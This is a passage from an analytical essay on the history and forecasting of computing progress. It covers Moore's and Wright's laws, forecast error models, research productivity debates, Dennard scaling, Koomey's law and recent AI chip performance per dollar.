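Other estimates for nearly the same years show much slower declines. In one that Tuomi cites, personal computer prices fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, halving about every 45 months. Nordhaus explains part of the disagreement between estimates. The US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, while his own index of the cost of computation fell by 50 to 58% a year, depending on the period. Much of what people buy in a computer is not computing hardware. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218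 Intel processor, and the disk drives, ports, software and case had probably been getting cheaper more slowly.

Kurzweil answered Tuomi from personal experience, in a reply that Rieber quotes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, neither the computer he used at MIT in 1967, which ran at a quarter of a million instructions per second (0.25 MIPS) and cost several million dollars, nor the 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000 could have existed. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)". Rieber points out that Tuomi had not said this, and attributes the disagreement to Tuomi using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil using it very loosely.

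If the first computer in Kurzweil's example cost $3 million and he bought the second in 2003, performance per dollar rose six-million-fold in 36 years, before any correction for inflation, with an average doubling time of about 19 months. But an exponential can be drawn through any two rising points, so the example can't show whether growth was steady. Tuomi argues more convincingly that it was not. However, Nagy and colleagues found that growth rates rose over the long run, and the desktop prices that Tuomi uses show the same, so the departures from a constant rate do not support pessimism.

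### How quickly forecasts go wrong

A trend can be useful for forecasting without being strictly exponential, provided we know how large the errors usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured them with a model called a random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Since costs in a random walk do not tend to return to the historical line, a forecaster should start from the latest cost and extend the average rate from there.

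Suppose the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead. New shocks will arrive during those years. The estimate of $\mu$ will also be slightly wrong, and that mistake repeats itself every year. Measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The fraction in front accounts for uncertainty about the size of the shocks, and is close to one when the record is long. Inside the brackets, $\tau$ is the contribution from accumulated shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ is the contribution from error in the estimated growth rate. The two are equal when $\tau = m$, so if thirty years of data are used to forecast more than thirty years ahead, error in the growth rate contributes more than future shocks do.

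Farmer and Lafond tested this by forecasting from each past year in their data, using only the previous five yearly changes, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Their 53 technologies gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Because good and bad years tend to come in runs, they added a correlation between successive shocks, and the formula then matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. They chose the strength of the correlation to produce this match, but one value had to fit twenty horizons, so the result is decent evidence for the model. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this properly.

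The choice of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than a forecaster could have expected. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and only a few are computer hardware.

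Computer hardware is also harder to forecast than most of the list, because the technologies that improve fastest have the largest shocks. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond report an average cost decline of 50% a year in logarithmic terms, and shocks with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, from 38 years of data. Their formula, with the correlation included, then gives these forecasts for the number of transistors a dollar buys:

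| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 15-fold to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590-fold to 820,000-fold |
| 50 | 72 billion-fold | 58 million-fold to 89 trillion-fold |

Even the bottom of the ten-year range is a large improvement. The fifty-year range spans a factor of about 1.5 million, and it is still too narrow because the calculation assumes that the underlying rate never changes. A fifty-year forecast also extends far beyond the 20 years covered by the test. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of fifty years or less, because longer records of computing show faster-than-exponential growth.

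### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

Bell and Gray (1997), two computer scientists at Microsoft, made a fifty-year forecast of this sort without a margin of error in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*. They put the growth of processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rates at 60% a year, and calculated that computers in 2047 would be 10 billion times as powerful as those of 1997 if that continued. But they considered only a 100,000-fold gain safe to predict. They reached that figure by combining an industry roadmap, which expected 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010, with growth of just 16% a year after that.

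By 2026, after 29 years, growth of 60% a year gives an increase of about 830,000-fold, while the cautious path gives about 4,800-fold.

In 1975 Gordon Bell correctly predicted that a shared computer system then costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997. But this required the price to fall by only about 20% a year, so that a dollar bought 25% more computer each year. Not everything in Bell and Gray's 1997 forecast improved by 60% a year either. They also mention that the bandwidth of local networks had been doubling every three years, which is 26% a year, and that the prices of complete computers typically improved by 20% a year.

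Memory chips fell behind forecasts fairly soon. Bell and Gray expected the capacity of a chip to rise from 32 megabytes in 1998 to 8 gigabytes in 2010, a 256-fold increase. According to textbook figures that Rieber quotes, capacity doubled every two years from 1998 to 2006, then only once more by 2010. The total increase was 32-fold, an eighth of what they had forecast, and averaged 33% a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about 4,000-fold in 29 years, which is close to the cautious path.

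A miss of this size was not unusual. Farmer and Lafond's figures for memory chips imply that a 12-year forecast based on 25 years of data is typically off by about a factor of nine in either direction. They measured cost rather than capacity, so the comparison is rough, but a forecast with a margin of error would probably have included the outcome in its range.

By the early 2010s, growth in clock speed had stalled and the price of disk storage had levelled off after floods in Thailand damaged factories. Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data series and found that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially, but thought it unclear how much longer this could last.

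## Why has a new technology so often taken over from an old one?

How long growth in computing can last depends partly on what has caused it. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, then transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and a better device was ready each time. Researchers have proposed several causes, but most of them explain steady improvement better than they explain why a new technology was ready to replace an old one.

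### Better tools make better tools

Kurzweil's explanation is feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers lead to faster improvement. A capability that improves in proportion to its current level grows exponentially, which is the case $p = 1$ in Ord's equation. Magee uses the same equation but doesn't require computers to design computers. In this version, knowledge accumulates because each advance leaves behind test results, design principles and instruments that inventors use for the next.

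The broader version fits the evidence better. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost records for 62 technologies and found that costs fell roughly exponentially well outside computing, for example in beer production and offshore gas pipelines, although the quality of the fit varied a lot. Cheaper beer doesn't help anyone design a brewery, so costs can fall exponentially without a technology improving itself. Self-improvement may still be one reason why computing has improved faster than brewing. Nordhaus's finding that progress in computing sped up after 1980 is compatible with this, but many other things changed in those years too.

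The equation also doesn't explain the growth rate or where a successor technology comes from. Magee considers the differences in growth rate between technologies the most interesting open problem. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes simulations by Arthur and Polak that come closer to explaining where successors come from. In them, logic circuits evolve towards several design goals, and more capable designs replace less capable ones. Complex circuits never appear unless circuits of intermediate complexity have appeared first. If real technologies work this way, an old technology helps make its successor possible. But the simulations do not model performance over time, so they give no growth rate.

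### Did Moore's law fulfil itself?

The chip industry may have chosen its own rate of progress. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because it changes people's behaviour. Chipmakers wrote roadmaps around Moore's forecast and coordinated research through SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, which is why many people think the forecast caused the progress.

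Magee calls this a fallacy. More than 40 other long-run records show exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and nobody had predicted any of them. Magee also estimates that computation had already improved about ten-million-fold before Moore wrote in 1965. Nordhaus's figures show little progress before the 1940s, but even on those figures, rapid growth began about twenty years before Moore wrote. Magee asks whether a 1965 forecast that batteries would improve by 35% a year would have given us an electric-car battery that fits in one hand and has a 300-mile range. Moore could spot the trend because chips improved tenfold in about three and a half years. An engineer working on batteries or turbines would have had to work for about forty years to see as much improvement.

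These are good reasons to think that exponential growth doesn't need a forecast and that a forecast didn't start this instance of it. They don't show that the roadmaps had no effect after 1965. A shared timetable could have made progress more regular by letting the suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machinery aim for the same date, and comparisons with batteries or turbines don't test this. But a well-known trend line is not enough to sustain exponential growth, since accelerator physicists had Livingston's chart for decades and the growth it tracked still slowed.

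### Room to shrink

Technologies that improve by shrinking can have much more distant limits than those that improve by growing. An engine has to be big enough to move a car, and a power line has to be long enough to reach a town, but a stored bit has no comparable minimum size because a smaller one serves its user just as well. Magee points out that technologies that get better as they get bigger run out of room. A trillionfold improvement by that route would take something like a wind turbine 100 million kilometres tall, about two-thirds of the way to the Sun.

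Moore's accounting for 1959 to 1975 supports this explanation, since far more of the growth came from fitting more components into the same area than from making chips larger. Shrinking also helps to explain why new technologies take over from old ones, because smaller switches tend to be faster and use less energy. A new kind of switch can therefore replace an older one by being smaller, even if it does the same job.

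But room to shrink doesn't determine how fast engineers will use it. Magee makes the similar point that scaling laws show where a particular device will reach its limits, but not how quickly. Some of the fastest progress also seems to involve no shrinking at all. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that, in Singh and colleagues' estimates, the domains that improve faster than chips are mostly software and algorithms. Software benefits from faster chips, though, so it is not a completely independent case.

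### Parts that improve separately

Koh and Magee attributed the faster progress of information technology to modularity. They built on Whitney's idea that constraints from losses and efficiency make energy systems harder to divide into independent parts. Magee added that engineers can work on many parts of a modular system at once, and can test a part without testing the whole system. This was still a hypothesis in 2008, because there was no objective way to measure how modular a technology is.

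*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) turned a similar idea into a formula. In its model, a technology has $n$ components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a component at random and changes it, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

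The simplest case has one component, with a cost $c$ between 0 and 1, and every new cost in that range is equally likely. A random change is an improvement with probability $c$, and a successful change brings the cost down to $c/2$ on average. With $t$ counting attempts, the cost therefore falls at roughly the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -\frac{c}{2}\times c = -\frac{c^2}{2},$$

so after many attempts it is proportional to $1/t$. A typical success halves the cost, but the next success then takes about twice as long to find.

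Now suppose each component affects $d$ components, including itself. A change survives only if all $d$ new costs together come out lower than before, which is much less likely. After many attempts,

$$c \propto t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\gamma d},$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the cost curve and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. Halving the cost takes $2^{\gamma d}$ times as many attempts as before. With $\gamma = 1$, that means twice as many attempts when $d = 1$, eight times as many when $d = 3$ and about a thousand times as many when $d = 10$. The number of components $n$ has no effect on the exponent, so a large design can improve quickly if its parts are nearly independent.

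In real designs, some components have more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues therefore replace $d$ with $d^*$, the design complexity. For each component, they find the smallest cluster through which a change can reach it, and $d^*$ is the size of the largest of these clusters. One badly placed component can therefore slow the whole technology's improvement, and can also make it erratic. In a simulated design where four components tied for slowest, the cost fell steadily because their good and bad luck averaged out. Where a single component was slowest, the cost fell in large drops separated by long waits.

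The model has a fixed pattern of connections, so it describes progress within a design but not the arrival of a new one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* also criticizes this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

The formula also gives cost as a function of the number of attempts, so cost falls exponentially over time only if attempts grow exponentially. If attempts grow at a logarithmic rate of 30% a year, cost falls by 30% a year when $\gamma d^* = 1$ and by 10% when $\gamma d^* = 3$. A difference in modularity could produce a gap about as large as the one between information and energy technology, but only if the number of attempts keeps growing.

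### More researchers for every doubling

In the chip industry, people did exactly that. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their "effective number of researchers" is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it treats money spent on equipment as if it had hired people. Research productivity is then

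$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of chip density}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}.$$

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, which is about 35% a year in logarithmic terms. The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by 94%, or about 7% a year. Growth looked steady because research effort rose about as fast as the difficulty did. This counts against the simplest feedback model, in which a constant research effort would have been enough to sustain that growth.

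Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the yearly gain in transistors per chip became about 1.16 million times as large. The transistor counts alone can't settle which definition is right. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the relevant question for anyone extrapolating an exponential. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviews the wider dispute and finds considerable agreement on the data, which show that constant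 effort has generally not produced constant percentage gains.

It is more certain that the required research effort rose than that it rose by a factor of 18. In one variation, Bloom and colleagues count only semiconductor research, which reduces the factor to 8. Guzey and colleagues then halve it to allow for research on other semiconductor products, such as solar cells, divide it by four for talent lost to software, and divide it by two for ageing, bureaucratic firms, which turns the increase into a decrease. These three adjustments are guesses, though, and Guzey and colleagues themselves consider it "extremely unlikely" that the required effort stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues argue that wages already correct for talent, since less able researchers earn less. Clancy also relays Kressel's objection that much chip research has other aims, such as energy efficiency. If so, chip density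 understates what the researchers achieved.

Studies that count patents are more encouraging. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled since 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* also finds rising returns in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, but infers that research results became obsolete faster. These findings are compatible with the chip figures, because a firm can get more patents for each dollar and still need more dollars for each doubling of chip density.

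Guzey and colleagues also point out that someone studying the same question a century or two earlier would have measured progress in gears, relays or vacuum tubes, without knowing that transistors were coming. Ideas can get harder to find within each technology while new technologies keep opening up more of them. This difficulty might even encourage a switch, since alternatives look more attractive when the old technology becomes expensive to improve. The chip data of Bloom and colleagues start in 1971 and cover a single technology, so they cannot show whether a switch makes progress easier again.

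To answer this objection, Bloom and colleagues turned to total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. By that measure, research productivity in the whole US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. But total factor productivity is a poor guide to computing. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

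Spending does not explain why some technologies improve faster than others, either. Magee compared three industries that had similar research budgets in 1965:

| Industry | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Pharmaceutical drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | under about 1% |

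Drug companies spent the most and improved the least by this measure, although drugs and chips are somewhat hard to compare. Magee also suspects that part of the relationship exists because improvement also leads to research spending, since better products bring in revenue that pays for research.

### Calendar time or effort?

If progress follows the calendar, forecasters can extend a line through past years. If it follows effort, they need to forecast the effort first. Moore's law, in the general form that researchers apply to other technologies, has cost falling exponentially with time:

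$$c(t) = c_0e^{-mt}.$$

The main rival is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936. It has cost falling as a power of cumulative production $y$, the total number of units that people have ever made:

$$c(y) = By^{-w}.$$

A typical value of $w$ is 0.32, which makes the 200th unit 20% cheaper than the 100th. The usual interpretation is learning by doing. Psychologists have found similar curves for individuals practising tasks such as rolling cigars or reading inverted text.

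The two laws look very different, but Sahal showed in 1979 that they can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as $y = y_0e^{gt}$. Then $t = \ln(y/y_0)/g$, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^{-m/g},$$

which is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. For example, let cost fall by 10% a year and cumulative production grow by 30% a year, both in logarithmic terms. Production then doubles every 2.3 years, and each doubling lowers cost by 21%. A believer in learning by doing and a believer in the calendar would both find that the data fit perfectly.

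The predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law would differ only if the growth rate of production changed. If cumulative production started growing by 60% a year, Wright's law would predict that cost falls by 20% a year, to 14% of its starting level after a decade, while Moore's law would still predict 37%.

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by forecasting from each past year in their 62 records, much as Farmer and Lafond did for Moore's law. Wright's law did best and Moore's was a close second, but differences between technologies affected forecast error about ten times as much as differences between laws. Sahal's argument explains the near-tie, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Nagy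 and colleagues expect Wright's law to forecast better over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially and a forecast based only on time misses the acceleration.

Patent counts can help distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law, because they do not always grow exponentially. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) examined 28 technological domains. An exponential in time fitted all 28 well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7, but a power law in the number of patents fitted nine very poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.5. In an earlier version of the study, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) reported that performance kept growing exponentially even where patenting did not. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, while Wright's law may suit a single design in one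 factory.

That is decent evidence that improvement tracks time more closely than effort, but patents are a crude measure of effort, so the poor fit may only show that they are a bad proxy. The same problem affects Singh and colleagues' study of 1,757 domains. The estimated rates of improvement run from 2% to 216% a year, with more than 80% of domains below 25%, and domains with many patents do not improve much faster than domains with few. But most of these rates are themselves estimated from patent citations, so the comparison is largely between two features of patents rather than between effort and measured performance.

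The Second World War provides a cleaner test of whether experience lowers costs. In ordinary markets low prices raise sales, so experience and low cost go together even if nobody learns anything from production. During the war, military need determined how much American factories made, and output rose steeply and then fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this to separate the effect of experience from that of time, with 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 products. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. Across the data, experience and a general time trend accounted for roughly equal shares of the fall in costs, though the effect of experience varied widely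 between products.

The study covers a few years of wartime manufacturing, so its findings may not apply to decades of successive computing technologies. Its "time" variable also includes everything except experience with the product in question. Research in other industries therefore counts as time, even though it is also effort.

Production experience seems least able to explain how one technology replaces another. Lafond and colleagues cite a study by Irwin and Klenow of seven memory-chip models, which found that experience carried over between generations in only two. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found substantial progress before commercial production began. However, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that Wright's law fits space launches across generations of rockets. Launch costs per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space. But cumulative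 payload also rises with time, so a good fit doesn't show that launching rockets made costs fall.

### How much could more researchers speed things up?

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the dispute over research productivity to AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, adding researchers, including AI ones, should revive economic growth, but if Fort and colleagues are right, something else may be the main constraint.

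Even if effort drives progress, extra researchers may not raise the growth rate permanently. In McNerney and colleagues' model with $\gamma d^* = 3$, if the number of attempts per year jumps tenfold and then grows at its old rate, costs eventually end up lower by a factor of $10^{1/3} \approx 2.2$ than they would have been, but then fall at their old rate. For costs to keep falling faster, the number of attempts has to keep growing faster.

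The time needed to build and test can further limit the benefit of adding researchers. Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, with six months for design and eighteen for building and testing. If ten times as many researchers could finish the design in a tenth of the time, the cycle would shrink to 18.6 months and progress would speed up by 29%. If unlimited researchers cut the design time to zero, the gain would be 33%. The gain could be larger if the researchers found bigger improvements in each cycle or replaced some physical tests with simulations. Magee doubts that adding participants necessarily shortens feedback time, and suspects that competitive industries already spend more on research than is useful.

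## How did computation keep growing after clock speeds stopped rising?

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. It rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz (GHz) in 2002, according to conference slides by Thompson (2020), which is growth of 33% a year. At that rate, chips would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018, but they ran at about 4 GHz. Computation per dollar kept growing, although not always quickly.

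### Dennard scaling

Switching a transistor means moving electric charge, and the power this takes is roughly

$$P = CV^2f,$$

where $C$ is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and its wiring hold per volt), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the frequency, or clock speed. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion.

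Suppose engineers shrink every length in a transistor to 0.7 of its previous value and cut the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the charge moved in each switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The current falls only to 0.7, so each switch takes 0.7 times as long and the frequency can rise 1.4-fold. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.48 of its old value. Each transistor's area falls to 0.49, so power per unit of area hardly changes. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and give off no more heat than before.

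The arithmetic changes completely if the voltage stays where it is:

| Change in one step | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per area | about 1 | about 2 | about 1.4 |

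Five steps at a fixed voltage would multiply the heat from each square millimetre by 32. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat would rise more than fivefold.

Dennard and colleagues tested their rules by building transistors with an insulating layer five times thinner than usual. The small devices behaved almost exactly like the large ones at a fifth of the voltage and current. The one exception was the small current that leaks through a transistor even when it is off. This leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and shrinking the transistor does not change that. Voltage could therefore keep falling only if chips leaked more or transistors became slower.

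*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) summarizes the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chipmakers and their suppliers used to coordinate their work. The roadmap projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and that their threshold voltage would fall almost to zero. The drawback was that leakage per unit of transistor width would rise a thousandfold.

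### The end of faster clocks

Clock speeds had also been rising faster than Dennard's rules allow. They doubled with each generation of chips, but Kahng attributes only a 1.4-fold gain to smaller transistors. The other 1.4-fold gain came from dividing the work into shorter steps, with less done in each clock cycle. If frequency doubles while lengths and voltage shrink to 0.7 times their previous values, power per area rises 40% each generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives this as the main origin of the power problem. Voltages had not always fallen on schedule either, and stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

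Designers eventually could not keep shortening the steps, because a clock pulse has a minimum workable length. They also reached a limit on power. The council's data include no processor above about 130 watts, which the council describes as the physical limit for air cooling.

In November 2004 Intel released a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz and used up to 115 watts. Its supply voltage was 1.2 to 1.425 volts, above the roadmap's figure of 1.0 for that year. Intel cancelled Tejas, a planned processor with still higher clock speeds, and began to advertise "adding value beyond GHz", as AnandTech reported at the time. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014) compares that Pentium with an Intel Core i7 released ten years later. The newer chip had about 11 times as many transistors and used less power, but its clock ran at 4.0 GHz, only 5% faster. The number of transistors had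 continued to follow Moore's law without Dennard scaling.

In Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* shows clock speed rising exponentially until 2016. According to its source note, the figures from 2001 onwards come from the roadmap's 2002 update. The roadmap's 2001 edition projected 4.0 GHz for 2004, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The 2004 figure was almost exactly right, but the 2016 figure was about seven times too high.

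The roadmap was a weak basis for a forecast because it listed what the industry would need as well as what it expected, a tension between "requirement" and "prediction" that Kahng mentions. Many entries also had no known engineering solution. In 2007 the roadmap cut its expected growth in clock speed from 17% to about 8% a year, partly to keep chips within 200 watts, but actual growth was slower still.

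Kurzweil usually put more weight on computation per dollar, which held up better than clock speed. Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser found that it was still growing exponentially about ten years after clock speeds levelled off. Thompson's figures, however, show annual growth in processor performance per dollar falling from 48% in 1994–2004 to 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. That decline lengthened the doubling time from 1.8 years to nine. Rieber and Muehlhauser counted instructions per second, a measure that may fully include extra processors on a chip even when ordinary programs cannot use them. Both sets of figures show growth after 2004, but they disagree about whether it slowed.

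### Koomey's law

The energy efficiency of computing grew steadily for even longer. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour, with the computer running at full speed, doubled every 1.57 years from the mid-1940s. This trend, now known as Koomey's law, continued through vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips, and by 2000 efficiency had risen more than ten-billion-fold. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger later reported in Electronic Design (2016) that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which reduces the improvement over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

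Efficiency in everyday use grew faster than this, because most computers run at full speed only 1–2% of the time and engineers could save a lot of electricity by turning off idle parts. Koomey and Naffziger estimate that the efficiency of AMD's laptop processors in typical use doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. They expected these savings to run out as idle power approached zero. Data centres that keep their machines busy save much less electricity this way, and their efficiency has grown at about the slower, full-speed rate.

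AI chips seem to have followed the slower rate too. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts their gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year and the doubling time at about 2.7 years, but 40% a year would mean doubling every 2.1 years. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. That implies a doubling time of 2.5 years, which is closer to the 2.7-year figure.

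### More cores and different chips

In an August 2004 keynote, *Why Hot Chips Are No Longer "COOL"* (Bryant, 2004), IBM presented the heat problem alongside Kurzweil's chart of five computing technologies and asked which technology would come next. No sixth technology has taken over so far. Engineers have kept silicon transistors but changed how they arrange and use them.

The industry had solved an earlier heat problem by changing the type of circuit. In the mid-1980s most processor designers moved to CMOS, which uses almost no power except when it changes state. CMOS was slower than the circuits it replaced, but the National Research Council estimates that it cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold. No comparable replacement was ready in 2004. Many of the devices then under development controlled the flow of electrons much as existing transistors did, so they would have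 met similar power limits.

Chipmakers turned first to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Power is proportional to frequency times the square of voltage, so a core running at 80% of its original voltage and frequency uses 0.8³, or 51%, of its original power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do 1.6 times as much work, provided the work can be divided between them. A more elaborate single core was a poor alternative. Kahng cites a rule of thumb that a new core design takes up two to three times the area of the old one but performs only 50% better.

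Work that cannot be divided limits the benefit. If a fraction $p$ of a program runs $s$ times as fast and the rest does not speed up at all, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole program:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

When 90% of the work divides perfectly among cores, four cores run it 3.1 times as fast as one, and sixteen run it 6.4 times as fast. The speed-up can't exceed 10 times, however many cores are added.

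Adding cores does not remove the power limit. At a fixed voltage and frequency, each doubling of transistor density raises power per area by 40%. A chip with a fixed power budget can run only 70% of its transistors at once after one doubling, and 34% after three. Engineers call the inactive part dark silicon. The industry can keep adding cores, but each one adds less performance unless energy efficiency also improves.

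Graphics processors (GPUs) take parallel work much further. Nvidia and others designed them to draw images, so most of the chip does arithmetic and relatively little of it handles complicated sequences of instructions. This suits neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), because different entries in the answer can be calculated at the same time. Moving a program from an ordinary processor to a GPU can bring a large gain, but only once. After that, progress depends on better GPUs.

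Chips became still more specialized with matrix units, circuits that carry out a whole block of multiplications and additions at once, which saves the time and energy of issuing a separate instruction for each. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025), an article based on Epoch AI's analysis, reports that a matrix unit working with 16-bit numbers is about ten times as fast as conventional arithmetic with 32-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for roughly a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about five for the matrix unit itself. Designers can still make these units larger, but they can't repeat the gain from introducing them.

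Some of the growth came from using shorter numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and in some cases 4 bits. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 make it about eight times as fast. Only two more halvings are possible before numbers reach a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink common formats further.

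Together, matrix units and the move to 4-bit numbers increased speed about 5 × 8 = 40-fold. Over ten years, that is 45% a year, without any improvement in the transistors. A chip's peak operations per second, counted at whatever number length is fastest, could therefore grow exponentially for a decade mostly through changes the industry cannot repeat.

### Larger packages and smaller transistors

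Manufacturers can also put more silicon into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, for example, join two large pieces of silicon that work as one processor. Engineers place stacks of memory chips beside them, partly because it is hard to get data from memory to the processor fast enough. In principle, they can add many more pieces or stack them higher.

But twice as much silicon tends to cost about twice as much and use about twice as much power, so larger packages raise performance per chip much more than performance per dollar. Savings come mainly from sending data over shorter distances. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack, because the inner layers are farther from the cooling surface. A single AI chip now draws about 1,000 watts, nearly eight times the limit that the National Research Council gave for air cooling. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory also limited the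 production of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processor silicon did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Transistor density was still improving in 2026. Epoch AI counts it among the three most important recent advances in AI chips, along with better chip designs and shorter number formats, although manufacturers are now working at close to the scale of individual atoms. Higher density does not automatically make transistors cheaper, since

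$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{manufacturing cost per unit of area}}{\text{transistors per unit of area}}.$$

If a new process fits 30% more transistors into each square millimetre but also costs 30% more per square millimetre, the cost per transistor stays the same. Customers may still want the new process because its transistors use less energy. For a data centre with a limited power supply, lower energy use can be worth more than a lower cost per transistor. So growth in density alone is no longer good evidence that the cost of computing is falling, and performance per dollar has to be measured directly.

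### What a dollar spent on AI chips buys

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* tracks 24 kinds of AI chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar for each quarter as the combined performance of all the chips sold, divided by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. It grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which is equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years.

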